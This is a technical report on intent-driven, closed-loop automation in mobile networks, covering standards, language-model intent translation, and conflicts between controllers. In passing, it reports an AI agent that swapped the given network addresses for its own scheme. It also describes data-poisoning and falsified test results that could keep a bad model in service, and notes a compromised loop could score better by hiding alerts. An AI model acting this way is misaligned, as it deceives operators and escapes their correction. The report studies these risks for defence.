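The handler can also suggest an "implicit intent", made up of expectations that the owner probably has but did not state. It infers them from information such as past intents and the condition of the network. For an energy request, it might ask whether the owner also cares about coverage or the number of users, and the owner can then revise the intent. This is the specification's most direct remedy for an incomplete wish, but it has several limits:

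- Handlers don't have to support implicit intents.
- 3GPP has left for further study how handlers should report the relative impact of each outcome.
- In the specification's example of an impact, a cell enters energy-saving mode. This doesn't tell the owner how many people would lose their signal.
- The handler must not report impacts on other owners' intents, because owners are not supposed to know about one another's. The energy team could therefore choose an outcome without learning that it harms a goal set by the emergency-services team.
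- Past intents are a poor guide to concerns that nobody has ever written down.

A utility function lets the owner express preferences between acceptable solutions. It combines measurements into a single number, weighting each by its importance. Suppose the owner scores energy saving *E* and download speed *S* from 0 to 100 and uses the function *U* = 0.7*E* + 0.3*S*. Plan A scores 100 for energy and 20 for speed, so its utility is 76. Plan B scores 75 for energy and 60 for speed, so its utility is 70.5, and the handler ranks plan A higher. With equal weights, plan A would have a utility of 60 and plan B 67.5, so the handler would rank plan B higher.

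The weights make the owner's preferences explicit, which helps when no solution satisfies everyone. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one measurement can outweigh a loss in another. If village coverage were one of the terms, a large enough energy saving could outweigh losing it. An operator that regards some coverage as essential should make it a firm limit and use the utility function only to choose among plans that respect it. The function also leaves out anything it doesn't measure. If plan A cuts off the village and a third plan keeps it connected but uses slightly more energy, plan A scores higher on *U*.

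### How ETSI ZSM and O-RAN differ

ETSI ZSM 011 covers intent-driven networks in general, and ETSI ZSM 016 covers closed loops that take their goals from intents. Both are less specific to mobile networks than 3GPP's model, which includes particular radio targets, such as the share of weak signals.

In an O-RAN network, a request has to become an A1 policy, which is closer to an instruction than a 3GPP intent is. *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an rApp on the slow controller platform turns the request into a policy and sends it over the A1 interface to the fast platform, where an xApp enforces it by changing how base stations share radio capacity. In the paper's example, the request is to give emergency video priority around a stadium until an event ends. The policy has to specify the traffic type, the cells, the action and the priority,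 and it can add details such as a delay target and a duration.

A policy like this leaves the xApp less to interpret, so the rApp must interpret more of the intent correctly. In the test system that Li and colleagues built, a validator rejects policies with the wrong format or unsupported values, but a policy that passes takes effect even if it doesn't match what the operator wanted. It then stays in force until the next intent for the same traffic and cells. If the policy named the wrong cells, the stadium's emergency video would get no priority, and no error message would appear.

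### How often language models mistranslate requests

Language models can now turn plain-language requests into such policies, with high accuracy when the requests are clear. In *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (2026), a baseline system translated 96.8 per cent of requests into correct A1 policies. A system that first mapped each request onto a formal contract got 499 out of 500 right. At that rate, an operator issuing 20 intents a day would get a wrong policy about every 25 days. At 98.9 per cent, the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's accuracy, it would get one every four or five days. Some of the baseline's wrong policies were valid in form but did not match what the user meant, so a format check would have missed them.

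Li and colleagues set a harder task. Some of their requests concern groups such as "the most loaded cells", which the model has to find in a table of measurements that may contain outdated or contradictory rows. On tables covering 57 cells, the language models GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 96.7 and 96.0 per cent accurate. Jev-1.13.0, a "decision model" that picks each field of the policy from a fixed list, was 90.7 per cent accurate, though the differences could be due to chance. Jev met the fast platform's one-second time limit on 99.8 per cent of calls, while GLM met it on 17.9 per cent.

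Real requests are probably harder than the benchmark's. The researchers fixed each correct answer first, had one model write a matching request, and kept the request only if a second model recovered the whole answer from it. This ensured that every request had a right answer, but it also removed requests that a reader could easily misunderstand.

Vague wording reduces accuracy in a related field, the translation of help-desk requests into rules about who may access which computer systems. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), accuracy ranged from 24.2 to 96.9 per cent across models, and one model's accuracy fell from 92.7 to 82.0 per cent when the wording was more abstract. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on its own engineers' requests, with the same mix of clear and vague wording that they normally use.

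How researchers count errors also matters. *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) measures accuracy as the share of individual fields that exactly match the correct answer. If a policy has eight fields and a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 85 per cent of its policies are entirely correct.

Some errors are also more dangerous than others. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models, with four prompts, on 716 requests. The models had to produce service-level objectives (SLOs), which are measurable requirements such as a maximum delay, and return an empty list for invalid requests. Their 28,640 responses contained more than 15,000 distinct wrong results. The study separates hallucinations, which contradict the request or the network data,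 from mere mistakes, such as a wrong last digit or "less than" instead of "at most". An empty value counts as a mistake because it states nothing false, but it could be the most dangerous error, since a missing minimum speed leaves users with no protection.

### From intent to working configuration

Language models can also write the commands that change network devices. Early benchmarks, such as NetConfEval in 2024, mostly compared a model's output with a reference answer, though many sets of commands can produce the same correct network. More recent tests run the commands. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) tested chatbots' first answers on routers in a small test network. ChatGPT's configurations worked fully and Gemini's nearly did, while LeChat's left routing tables incomplete.

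*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents much more broadly, with 480 tasks on emulated networks of several routers. An agent had up to 20 turns to read configurations, apply commands and run diagnostics. After it submitted its work, hidden tests checked how the network behaved. The researchers ran each model with and without "thinking", in which it reasons at length before acting. The last column below, calculated from their results, is the share of submissions that failed, including those made before the agent had changed anything.

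| Model | Thinking | Tasks passed | Submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 65.6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 79.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 85.2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 73.8% | 20% |

The last column roughly indicates how far to trust a handler that declares its own work finished. Even the best agent was wrong roughly one time in 23. Stronger models are now available and would probably do better, but the networks were small and simple compared with an operator's.

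Liu and colleagues identify four kinds of failure. Some agents did not know a protocol or command, some kept running checks without making progress, and some gave up after an unexpected response. The fourth kind is the most worrying for an operator because the result can look sensible. In one task, an agent replaced the network addresses it had been given with its own addressing scheme, producing a coherent configuration that was not the one the task required.

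A successful run shows why agents need to check their work. The agent had three routing goals, and the rule it added for the third replaced its rule for the first. The router accepted the command without an error, so the agent discovered the problem only when it looked at the routes. It then moved the third rule elsewhere. In the DeepSeek runs, checks like this made up more than half of the actions the researchers counted.

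The hidden tests can miss side effects, however, because they check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly prohibits it. An agent could pass every test and still break a connection that the task didn't mention, just as it could fulfil an incomplete intent and still break something the operator needed.

*AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) proposes several safeguards for structured policies written by a language model. Software would send a policy back for correction until its format was valid, a further check would look for conflicts with existing policies, and an engineer would deal with any that remained. The paper leaves open which properties an operator can guarantee before deployment. Valid syntax and consistency with other intents are plausible candidates, but the operator may have to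 take measurements during operation to find out whether the network does what the intent requires.

None of these safeguards would supply a missing requirement. The prompts in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* forbid models to add requirements that the request does not state. The rule is sensible for a translator because an invented limit could do harm, but a model that follows it perfectly will leave any gaps in the request unfilled. An operator could keep the rule and add a separate step, similar to 3GPP's implicit intent, in which software proposes missing requirements and an engineer accepts or rejects them. For the energy request, the engineer would at least have to decide whether every village must keep its signal.

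## How does a closed loop act on an intent, and what can go wrong at each stage?

Once a handler accepts an intent, a closed loop usually fulfills it. ETSI's specification *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (ZSM 009-1, 2021) describes a loop with four stages. The stages share a data store that ETSI calls "knowledge", which holds configurations, past measurements and records of earlier actions.

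| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measurements, alarms and logs | Data in a usable form | The data are late, missing or false |
| Analysis | Those data and the network's history | An account of what happened and why | The diagnosis is wrong |
| Decision | The diagnosis | A plan of action | The plan is a poor remedy |
| Execution | The plan | Commands to the network | Only part of the plan takes effect |

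A use case from ETSI (2024) describes how an intent passes through these stages, and the energy intent for the northern district can pass through them too. Suppose a motorway closes at 2:00 and hundreds of drivers move slowly through a town where the controller has switched off several carriers.

1. Monitoring collects download speeds, which have fallen below the target of 20 megabits per second.
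2. Analysis traces the fall to congestion at one site and finds possible remedies, such as switching a carrier back on or moving phones to a neighbouring site.
3. Decision selects the remedy that best serves the intent, in this case the carrier.
4. Execution sends the commands to the base station.
5. The handler checks whether the network now fulfils the intent.

A mistake in an early stage can pass through later stages that are working correctly. If monitoring supplies speeds from an hour ago, the other stages may work perfectly and still leave the drivers without service. An operator therefore has to test the whole loop, with bad data as well as good.

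### Monitoring

Some data are late because the network reports them only at intervals. ETSI's study *Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (ZSM 009-3, 2023) mentions measurements that arrive every 5 minutes, every 15 minutes or every hour. Drivers who arrived five minutes ago would barely change an hourly average.

A loop on a central computer has more processing power than one beside the base station, but its data and commands have further to travel, which adds to the delay, and the connection may fail. ETSI suggests combining a small local loop, which makes quick and simple decisions, with a central loop that does the heavier analysis. The local loop can keep running if it loses contact with the central one.

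Missing data can be more dangerous than late data. Suppose a base station is still serving customers but has lost its connection to the management system, so no traffic counts arrive. If the monitoring software fills the gap with zeros, a busy site looks idle, and the energy controller may choose to switch off carriers there.

An intruder could also supply false data. ETSI's study *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation Security aspects* (ZSM 017, 2026) gives the example of a fake fault report. The loop responds as designed and assigns extra capacity to a problem that doesn't exist, which could leave too little for real customers. An intruder who also alters the logs may delay discovery of the attack.

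### How late data can make a loop unstable

Late data can turn a loop that would otherwise settle into one whose swings grow wider over time. Suppose a carrier handles 100 megabits per second more traffic than intended, and a loop corrects this by moving traffic to and from a neighbouring carrier. Let *e*(*t*) be the excess at step *t*, with a negative value if the carrier has too little traffic. At each step the loop corrects a fraction *k* of the error it measures. With fresh data, the error at the next step is

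*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *e*(*t*)

The error shrinks towards zero if 1 − *k* lies between −1 and 1, so the loop settles when *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, the loop removes the whole error in one step. If *k* is 1.5, the loop overshoots, but each error is half the size of the one before.

Now suppose the data are one step old. The loop corrects the error that existed a step ago:

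*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t* − 1)

This loop settles only when *k* is between 0 and 1. The table starts with an error that has been 100 for at least one step.

| Step | Fresh data, *k* = 1.5 | Late data, *k* = 1.5 | Late data, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −125 | −25 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 175 | −25 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 362.5 | −12.5 |
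| 6 | 1.6 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −443.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −593.8 | 6.3 |

With *k* = 1.5, both loops reach −50 at step 1. The loop with fresh data measures −50 and moves 75 megabits per second of traffic back to the carrier. The loop with late data still reads 100, so it moves another 150 megabits per second away from the carrier, which already has too little traffic.

The limit of 1 can be derived by assuming that the error is multiplied by a constant *z* at each step. The equation then becomes *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0, and the product of its two solutions is *k*. Once *k* exceeds 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √*k* per step. For *k* = 1.5, the swings grow by about 22 per cent per step. For *k* = 1, the ideal setting for fresh data, they stay the same size. If the data are two steps old, the limit falls further,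 to about 0.62.

On a real network the swings would stop growing when one carrier was empty or the other full, but customers would still get poor service as traffic moved back and forth between the two. The operator could choose a smaller *k*, or make the loop wait until the effect of one correction shows up in the data before making the next. Both remedies slow the loop's response to a real surge.

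The loop with *k* = 1.5 would pass in a simulator that supplies measurements instantly. The safety case should therefore state how old the data may be and include measurements of their actual age on the live network. One defeater is that delays may be longest during a major fault, when the same management systems must also process thousands of alarms.

False data can do harm without making the loop visibly unstable. Suppose a faulty counter or an intruder adds 30 to every reading. With fresh data, the loop follows *e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k*(*e*(*t*) + 30). For any *k* between 0 and 2, it settles at *e* = −30, where the carrier handles 30 megabits per second less than intended but the measured error is zero. The operator needs a measurement from another source to discover the mistake.

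### Analysis

Even accurate, timely data can have several explanations. Low traffic at 3 a.m. may mean that people are asleep, or that a fault is preventing their phones from connecting. An energy controller that treats low traffic as low demand could respond to the fault by switching off another carrier.

ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a user reports stuttering video while all KPIs appear normal. An ordinary loop does not respond because none of its alarm conditions is met. ETSI proposes a second, "proactive" loop that would reason about possible causes and then redesign the first loop to deal with them.

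This could help with faults that nobody anticipated, but each redesign would weaken the evidence from earlier tests, as continued learning would. ETSI describes autonomous systems as "adaptive but less predictable" than automated ones.

Li and colleagues tested language models on imperfect tables of measurements, and the models made some mistakes even though nobody was trying to deceive them. An intruder could choose changes to the measurements that mislead a model more than ordinary errors do.

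An intruder can also interfere with the analysis rather than the measurements. In ZSM 017, ETSI considers changes to the results of the analysis and to the conditions it is set to detect. For example, if someone raises the alarm threshold for congestion from 80 to 100 per cent of capacity, every measurement remains correct but the decision stage receives the alarm too late.

### Decision

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad plan, for instance if the remedy is too slow. In ZSM 009-3, ETSI suggests that a loop should record how long each kind of action takes to have an effect, and choose one that will work before customers notice the problem. If speeds in the town will become unacceptable in ten minutes, restarting a carrier would help within three, while a larger reconfiguration that takes twenty would be too late, even if it eventually gave better results.

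ETSI regards the slower action as useful for problems that develop slowly or that the loop can predict. The choice therefore depends on estimates of how much time is left and how long the action will take. If the loop's estimate for a restart comes from quiet nights, it may be too low when many sites need a restart at once.

A learned loop with too little experience to choose an action can try actions and observe the results, but on a live network these experiments can affect real customers. ETSI notes that random choices may be unsuitable for critical networks and suggests using expert knowledge to restrict experiments to a safe range. An operator might let the energy controller experiment only where another carrier covers the same area. That would protect the farmhouse at the edge of coverage, provided the coverage map is correct.

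The threats at this stage concern the model behind the decisions. ZSM 017 lists three main ones:

- An intruder could add misleading examples to the training data, so that the model makes bad choices later.
- Someone could falsify the model's test results. Because operators use such results to decide whether to retrain, replace or pause a model, a bad one might stay in service.
- A thief could copy the model and study it for weaknesses.

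The first two also undermine the safety case directly, because training records and test results are part of its evidence. An operator should protect those records and results as carefully as it protects the controller.

### Execution

A plan usually contains several operations, and the network may carry out only some of them. Suppose the energy controller's plan is to move phones from one carrier to another and then switch the first carrier off. If the move fails but the switch-off succeeds, the phones lose their connection. Each command may be valid on its own, so the operator has to make the switch-off depend on proof that the move worked.

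ETSI's ZSM 009-3 distinguishes between an action's "efficiency", which is whether it did what it was supposed to do, and its "impact", which is whether it solved the problem without causing new ones. In ETSI's example, a loop moves selected phones from the congested 4G part of a network to 5G. If 190 out of 200 phones move, the efficiency is 95 per cent. But the impact is low if 4G is still congested or if the moved phones have overloaded 5G.

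The distinction between efficiency and impact fits the two halves of a network controller's safety claim better than a record of successful commands does. But a loop can assess only the side effects it measures. If it doesn't measure lost coverage, both efficiency and impact look excellent when the energy controller switches off the village's only carrier.

The loop also needs to check whether its commands were carried out. ZSM 009-1 requires it to log its actions, but makes feedback from execution to monitoring optional. Without that feedback, the next cycle may start from the assumption that all forty carriers are off when five are still on. The logging requirement doesn't cover the results of actions or the reasons for them, which an investigator would want to know.

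Execution depends on an inventory of equipment and a catalogue of available services. If either is wrong, the loop may carry out a correct plan on the wrong equipment. ETSI warns in ZSM 017 that an intruder could alter them, though a clerical error could have the same effect. For example, if an entry wrongly listed a second carrier for the village, switching off the first would look harmless.

### Shared knowledge

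A mistake in the shared knowledge can outlast the cycle that produced it. If the controller records that switching off the village's carrier improved performance on every target, it may make the same choice the next night with higher confidence.

The mistake could also spread from one loop to others. ETSI proposes in ZSM 009-3 that loops doing the same job in different places pool their experience, and that new loops start with it. Each loop would then have less to learn for itself, and experience of more situations should improve its choices. But hundreds of controllers could also learn from one misleading success to switch off isolated carriers.

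ZSM 017 also covers deliberate changes to shared knowledge, and leaks that reveal known problems to attackers. An operator could limit both kinds of damage by recording where each piece of knowledge came from and testing it in one district before sharing it. The operator would also need a way to remove bad knowledge from every loop that has used it.

### What security measures can protect

In ZSM 017, ETSI most often recommends strict access control and integrity protection, which uses methods such as digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes to data. These defend well against someone who alters a measurement on its way to the loop. But a signature shows only that the data came from a particular source and did not change. A wrong value from a faulty counter, or from a base station under an intruder's control, can still carry a valid signature.

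The intent needs protection from tampering too. In one of ETSI's examples, the owner asks for "high" security for web traffic, and the loop sets up a firewall and two further inspection systems. If an intruder changes "high" to "low", the loop sets up only the firewall. The altered intent has a valid format and the loop carries it out correctly, so the handler can accurately report success. The owner could detect the change only by comparing the intent in force with the one it originally approved.

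ETSI also considers attacks in which an intruder forges or alters a message telling a loop to pause or resume. A safety case that relies on engineers being able to stop a loop should therefore include evidence that nobody else can send those messages.

Another proposal is to give each loop a trust score that changes with its behaviour. In ETSI's illustration, a loop with three alerts in 24 hours and delays of 200 milliseconds scores 40 out of 100. A second loop, with no security breaches, delays of 50 milliseconds and 95 per cent uptime, scores 90. A superior loop could then isolate the first and give its work to the second.

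The scores would help contain a visibly misbehaving loop, but they are weak evidence of safety. A loop with 95 per cent uptime is unavailable for an average of 72 minutes a day, which could be unacceptable if it protects emergency calls. In the example, the first loop loses points for alerts it reported itself, so a compromised loop might score better by reporting none.

ZSM 017 analyses deliberate attacks, so it cannot replace a study of accidental faults such as late data and incomplete execution. The security capabilities it lists are only "potential requirements", which ETSI plans to review and may refine, include in a specification or drop.

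### Which controls are requirements

ETSI's specifications use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Of the 24 general requirements in ZSM 009-1, seven use "shall" and 17 use "should". The main controls have the following status:

| Status | Controls |
|---|---|
| Required by ETSI in ZSM 009-1 | Log the loop's actions; give each loop a goal and a unique identifier |
| Recommended in ZSM 009-1 | Detect abnormal stages and report them; keep an audit trail of AI decisions; control a loop while it runs |
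| Optional in ZSM 009-1 | Compare the network before and after an action; escalate a problem that the loop can't solve |
| Proposed by ETSI in the study ZSM 009-3 | Check a model's confidence; record the timing, efficiency and impact of actions; provide a fallback |
| Proposed by ETSI in the study ZSM 017 | Score the trustworthiness of loops; give each loop only the permissions it needs, for as long as it needs them |

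A supplier can therefore comply with ZSM 009-1 without offering several controls that a safety case would need. The operator can require these controls in its contract but still has to test whether they work.

The specification divides a loop's life into preparation, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Designers define the goals and boundaries during preparation. Once the loop is running, the operator can select another of those goals or change the numbers in the current one, but cannot add a new goal. This makes it easier to test every goal in advance. A changed number can still take the loop outside the range the operator has tested, for instance if the operator lowers the nightly energy target from 3,200 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours. The safety case should therefore state the tested range.

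If a supplier has already assembled the loop, ETSI's scope excludes its preparation phase and internal workings. Compliance therefore provides evidence about the loop's connections to other systems, but the operator has to get evidence about the loop's decisions from the supplier or from its own tests.

### How engineers supervise a loop

Engineers can supervise a loop through pause points, where it stops and waits for permission to continue. With a pause point after the decision stage, an engineer could read the energy controller's plan and approve, change or stop it. The operator can also set a time limit for responding and decide whether the loop continues or stops if nobody answers in time.

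Neither choice is safe for every action. Stopping is the cautious option when the plan is to switch carriers off, because customers keep the coverage they have, but it leaves the stranded drivers without service if the plan is to switch a carrier back on for them. An operator could set different defaults for the two kinds of plan, but only if the software can reliably tell them apart. A plan that switches some carriers off and others on would need to be split or sent to an engineer who is certain to answer.

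Approval also takes time. If the loop starts new cycles while earlier plans are waiting, the engineer may approve corrections based on old data, and a loop that was stable without approval could start to oscillate. To prevent this, the loop could discard a waiting plan when newer measurements arrive, or wait for the engineer's answer before starting a new cycle.

Pausing on demand is an optional feature and takes effect only at the next pause point. ZSM 009-1 also describes a way to disable particular actions, which the operator could use to prevent the controller from ever switching off the village's carrier. Disabling an action known to be dangerous is more dependable than expecting an engineer to spot it in a long plan at 2:00. Deactivation stops the whole loop, but a safe shutdown also requires a plan for the settings the controller leaves behind.

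In *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers* (2021), Nurit Sprecher, who was vice chair of the ETSI group that wrote the specification, expects people to supervise closed loops less as more loops run safely and trust grows. But as with gradual release, a good record under supervision partly reflects the engineers' work, so before removing a pause point, the operator should check what engineers changed or stopped there.

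### Delegation and escalation

In a large network, loops also supervise other loops. A superior loop can delegate a goal to a subordinate one, for example by setting the RAN's loop a target of saving 800 kilowatt-hours a night. The delegation specifies the subordinate's limits and when it should escalate, which means reporting a problem that it can't solve within those limits. The report can describe the problem and what the subordinate has already tried.

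ETSI requires the relevant service to support goal management but makes escalation optional. An operator could therefore have a system that passes goals down through several layers but has no dedicated way to pass problems back up. Escalation matters more for a safety case than goal management does, because it brings in a person or system with more information and wider powers.

Escalation also depends on the subordinate loop detecting its own failure. In the village example, every target improves when the carrier is switched off, so the loop detects nothing to escalate. A count of breached goals, one of the metrics 3GPP (2025) lists for its closed-loop specification, TS 28.567, would also miss the problem. The operator could add another condition, such as escalating whenever the number of connected phones in any village falls by half within ten minutes. This would cause some false alarms,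 but it doesn't rely on the targets, which didn't reveal the problem.

In ZSM 009-3, ETSI notes that pausing a superior loop usually pauses its subordinates, but that a subordinate with an independent goal may continue. It proposes that the pause message specify whether subordinates should pause too. Otherwise, an engineer might pause the main energy loop and wrongly believe that no more carriers will be switched off.

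### When a loop should doubt its own model

ETSI describes two ways to detect that a model may be unreliable. The first uses the model's own confidence. Many models that choose between diagnoses give each one a score, and the scores add up to 1. If "low demand" gets 0.52 and "radio fault" gets 0.48, the scores are close enough to justify collecting more data before acting. But a model can give 0.98 to the wrong answer, especially when the situation is unlike those in its training data.

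The second method compares current data with the training data. A model trained on ordinary weeknights might receive very different traffic during a festival or an evacuation, and the loop could then switch to a model trained for such conditions. This catches some cases in which the first method gives false reassurance. It would still miss a fault whose effects resemble the training data, such as one that causes low traffic at 3:00, when traffic is often low anyway.

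A loop can sometimes resolve the doubt by requesting a new measurement. ETSI suggests running a simple model on routine data, then using extra data and a more complex model if the result is inconclusive. The energy controller might order a test connection through the suspect site before switching anything off. A successful test would be much better evidence that the site works than a high confidence score, but it would take time and might not cover the site's whole area.

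The stated scope of ZSM 009-3 includes ways to set and evaluate levels of human oversight, autonomy and confidence, but none of its clauses defines these levels or specifies how much confidence a loop needs before it acts alone. The operator therefore has to set its own thresholds and justify them with tests. It might reasonably require more confidence before a loop switches off a village's only carrier than before it switches off one of five in a city centre.

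ETSI recommends that future standards specify how a learning loop should escalate or fall back when conditions are abnormal, for example when it has too little knowledge to choose an action. Until standards do, each operator needs its own fallback. The energy controller could order every carrier back on and call an engineer. That would waste some electricity but restore the village's signal if the commands got through.

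## What happens when controllers that each work correctly interfere with one another?

An operator can test every controller separately and still end up with an unstable network, because each controller changes the conditions in which the others work. Suppose an energy controller lowers a base station's transmit power when traffic is light. Signals weaken at the edge of the cell, the area the base station covers, so a coverage controller raises the power again. Energy use then exceeds the energy controller's target, and the cycle repeats. Phones at the cell edge keep losing and regaining service, even though both controllers are working as designed.

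O-RAN makes such combinations likely because an operator can install applications from several suppliers on one platform. Each supplier may know little about how the others' products behave. The conflict reports in 3GPP's intent specification cover clashes between stated goals, but the problem here comes from the actions the two controllers choose.

### O-RAN's three types of conflict

*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) summarises the three types in the O-RAN Alliance's specifications:

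- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. The energy and coverage controllers do this with transmit power.
- In an indirect conflict, applications change different parameters that affect the same part of the network's operation. For example, one application changes an antenna's tilt while another changes the point at which phones move to a neighbouring cell. Both changes shift the boundary between the cells, and together they may shift it too far.
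- In an implicit conflict, applications with different goals interfere in a way that isn't obvious. Suppose an energy application switches off a carrier and its phones crowd onto a neighbouring site. An application there finds room for them by shrinking a lightly used slice, a share of the network set aside for one kind of traffic. If that slice belongs to ambulance crews, they may lack capacity when they next need it.

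According to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), direct conflicts are the easiest to detect because both commands set the same parameter. The platform can compare them before either reaches a base station. To detect an indirect conflict, software has to analyse how a KPI changed after both applications acted, and an implicit conflict may take even longer to find. An rApp on the slow platform can also conflict with an xApp on the fast one, so checking each platform separately isn't enough.

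The distinction between indirect and implicit conflicts partly depends on what the operator already knows. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes software that uses a catalogue of which parameters affect which KPIs. When a KPI gets worse, the software reports an indirect conflict if the catalogue contains the link and an implicit one if it doesn't. It can detect either kind only if the KPI is being measured. An empty conflict log is therefore weak evidence that a village kept its signal, because the village may lose its signal without worsening any KPI in the catalogue.

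A full log can also mislead. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network with five phones and three slices. One xApp gave each slice about 25 to 39 per cent of the cell's capacity, while another guaranteed 40 per cent to one phone in each slice. The network could never satisfy both, because each guarantee exceeded its slice's share and the three guarantees totalled 120 per cent.

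In 17 minutes the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts, as the researchers defined them. Because it ignored repeats within 20 seconds, it would log a single conflict that lasted the whole run about 50 times. The 49 indirect conflicts could therefore be one lasting conflict, and the 147 direct conflicts could be one on each of the three slices. The experiment shows that software can detect such conflicts on real equipment, but not how often they occur on a commercial network.

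Sinha and colleagues also found that slices often exceeded their configured maximum capacity, including in 39 per cent of the measurements from one part of the run. The base station used the maximum as a weighting, not a firm limit. An operator whose safety case relies on such a limit should check that the equipment enforces it.

### How 3GPP classifies conflicts between loops

3GPP's closed-loop specification, TS 28.567, covers the whole network and classifies conflicts differently. The European edition, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), describes four main types:

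| Conflict | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One loop changes something that another is measuring | An energy loop switches off a cell while a load-balancing loop is reading its traffic |
| Trigger | Loops start in an order that spoils their data | An energy loop acts just after a handover loop has taken its measurements |
| Action | Two loops set the same thing to different values | One loop adds capacity to raise data speeds, and another removes it to save energy |
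| Metric value | One loop's action worsens a KPI that another loop is responsible for | A loop lowers an antenna's tilt to reduce interference, and more handovers fail |

Action conflicts resemble O-RAN's direct conflicts, and metric-value conflicts resemble its indirect and implicit ones. The other two types have no close O-RAN equivalent, but they are useful in a safety case because they deal with bad data before it leads to a bad command. A handover moves a phone from one cell to another during a call or data session. One remedy in the specification is to run the handover loop after every energy-saving change, so that it uses up-to-date measurements.

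3GPP also classifies conflicts by timing. Two actions are concurrent if the second occurs before the effect of the first appears. That effect takes a few seconds to appear for load balancing but can take several minutes for a handover decision. If two loops act within that time, neither can separate its own effects from the other's, and a loop that learns from its results might learn the wrong relationship between its actions and their effects.

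When the actions are further apart in time, the second loop may undo the first one's work, and the setting "ping-pongs" between two values. According to the specification, this is more likely than a simultaneous clash. A checker that compares only commands arriving together would miss it.

### What the conflict-management entity does

The specification includes a "conflict management and coordination entity", which can be another closed loop, an AI model or any other suitable software. It can handle an action conflict as follows:

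1. A loop submits its planned action, along with limits on how far other loops may change performance in the same area afterwards.
2. The entity compares the plan with other loops' plans and with changes they have already made.
3. It records any conflict as potential or actual.
4. It recommends a compromise plan for each loop, and may specify the order in which they should act.

After an action, the affected loops can rate its impact from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (good). This helps when a loop's effects spread further than expected. In one of the specification's examples, a loop changes cell A and expects effects in cells A to D, but the change also affects cells E and F. The ratings reveal the mistake only if another loop is monitoring E and F.

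3GPP recommends that control loops coordinate through a coordinating entity but carry out their own actions. If loops coordinated directly with one another, they might exchange too many messages, and if the entity carried out every action, too much responsibility would rest on one component. But because commands don't pass through the entity in the recommended design, a faulty loop could send one that the entity never approved.

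The rules for settling a conflict also need care, because a priority of 1 is the lowest for a loop, on a scale of 1 to 10, but the highest for an intent. An engineer who copied a priority of 1 from an emergency-call intent to the loop serving it would give that loop the lowest priority.

Another rule gives priority to the loop that misses its target by the larger percentage. A loop that guarantees 200 megabits per second and delivers 100 misses by 50 per cent. Suppose an emergency-call loop has a target of connecting 99.9 per cent of calls and connects 98 per cent, while an energy loop exceeds its budget by 20 per cent. The energy loop would get priority because the emergency loop misses its target by only about 2 per cent, even though 20 times as many calls fail as the target allows. The operator should rank harms directly before using this rule.

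The specification also lets the operator tell a loop that it has achieved "ultimate trust" and that its decisions no longer need coordination. Its record comes from working with a particular set of other loops, so it provides little evidence about how the loop will interact with one installed later. The exemption should at least end whenever the set of loops changes.

Every requirement in the specification's section on conflicts uses "should", so none is strictly compulsory. 3GPP also doesn't say how much degradation should count as a conflict, so two operators could follow the specification, choose different thresholds and count very different numbers of conflicts on identical networks.

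### How the remedies compare

An operator has several ways to deal with a conflict. For the energy and coverage controllers, they work like this:

| Remedy | What happens to the power cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The coverage command always wins | The network may miss savings that would have done no harm |
| Suppression | The operator doesn't let both controllers run together | It loses the benefits of one of them |
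| Rollback after harm | The cut takes effect, then software reverses it | Customers experience the harm first |
| Joint optimisation | Software chooses a power level between the two requests | The choice depends on predictions and on how the operator weights its goals |
| Negotiation | The controllers agree on a power level | It takes time, and suppliers have to build for it |

Fixed priority is the simplest conflict-resolution method to test. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, ran two xApps on a real base station with two slices and up to three phones. One xApp gave a priority slice more capacity as phones joined it, while the other divided capacity equally. With one phone in each slice, both xApps gave each slice 50 per cent. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first xApp gave that slice 58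 per cent while the second still gave it 50, so they began overwriting each other's settings every few seconds.

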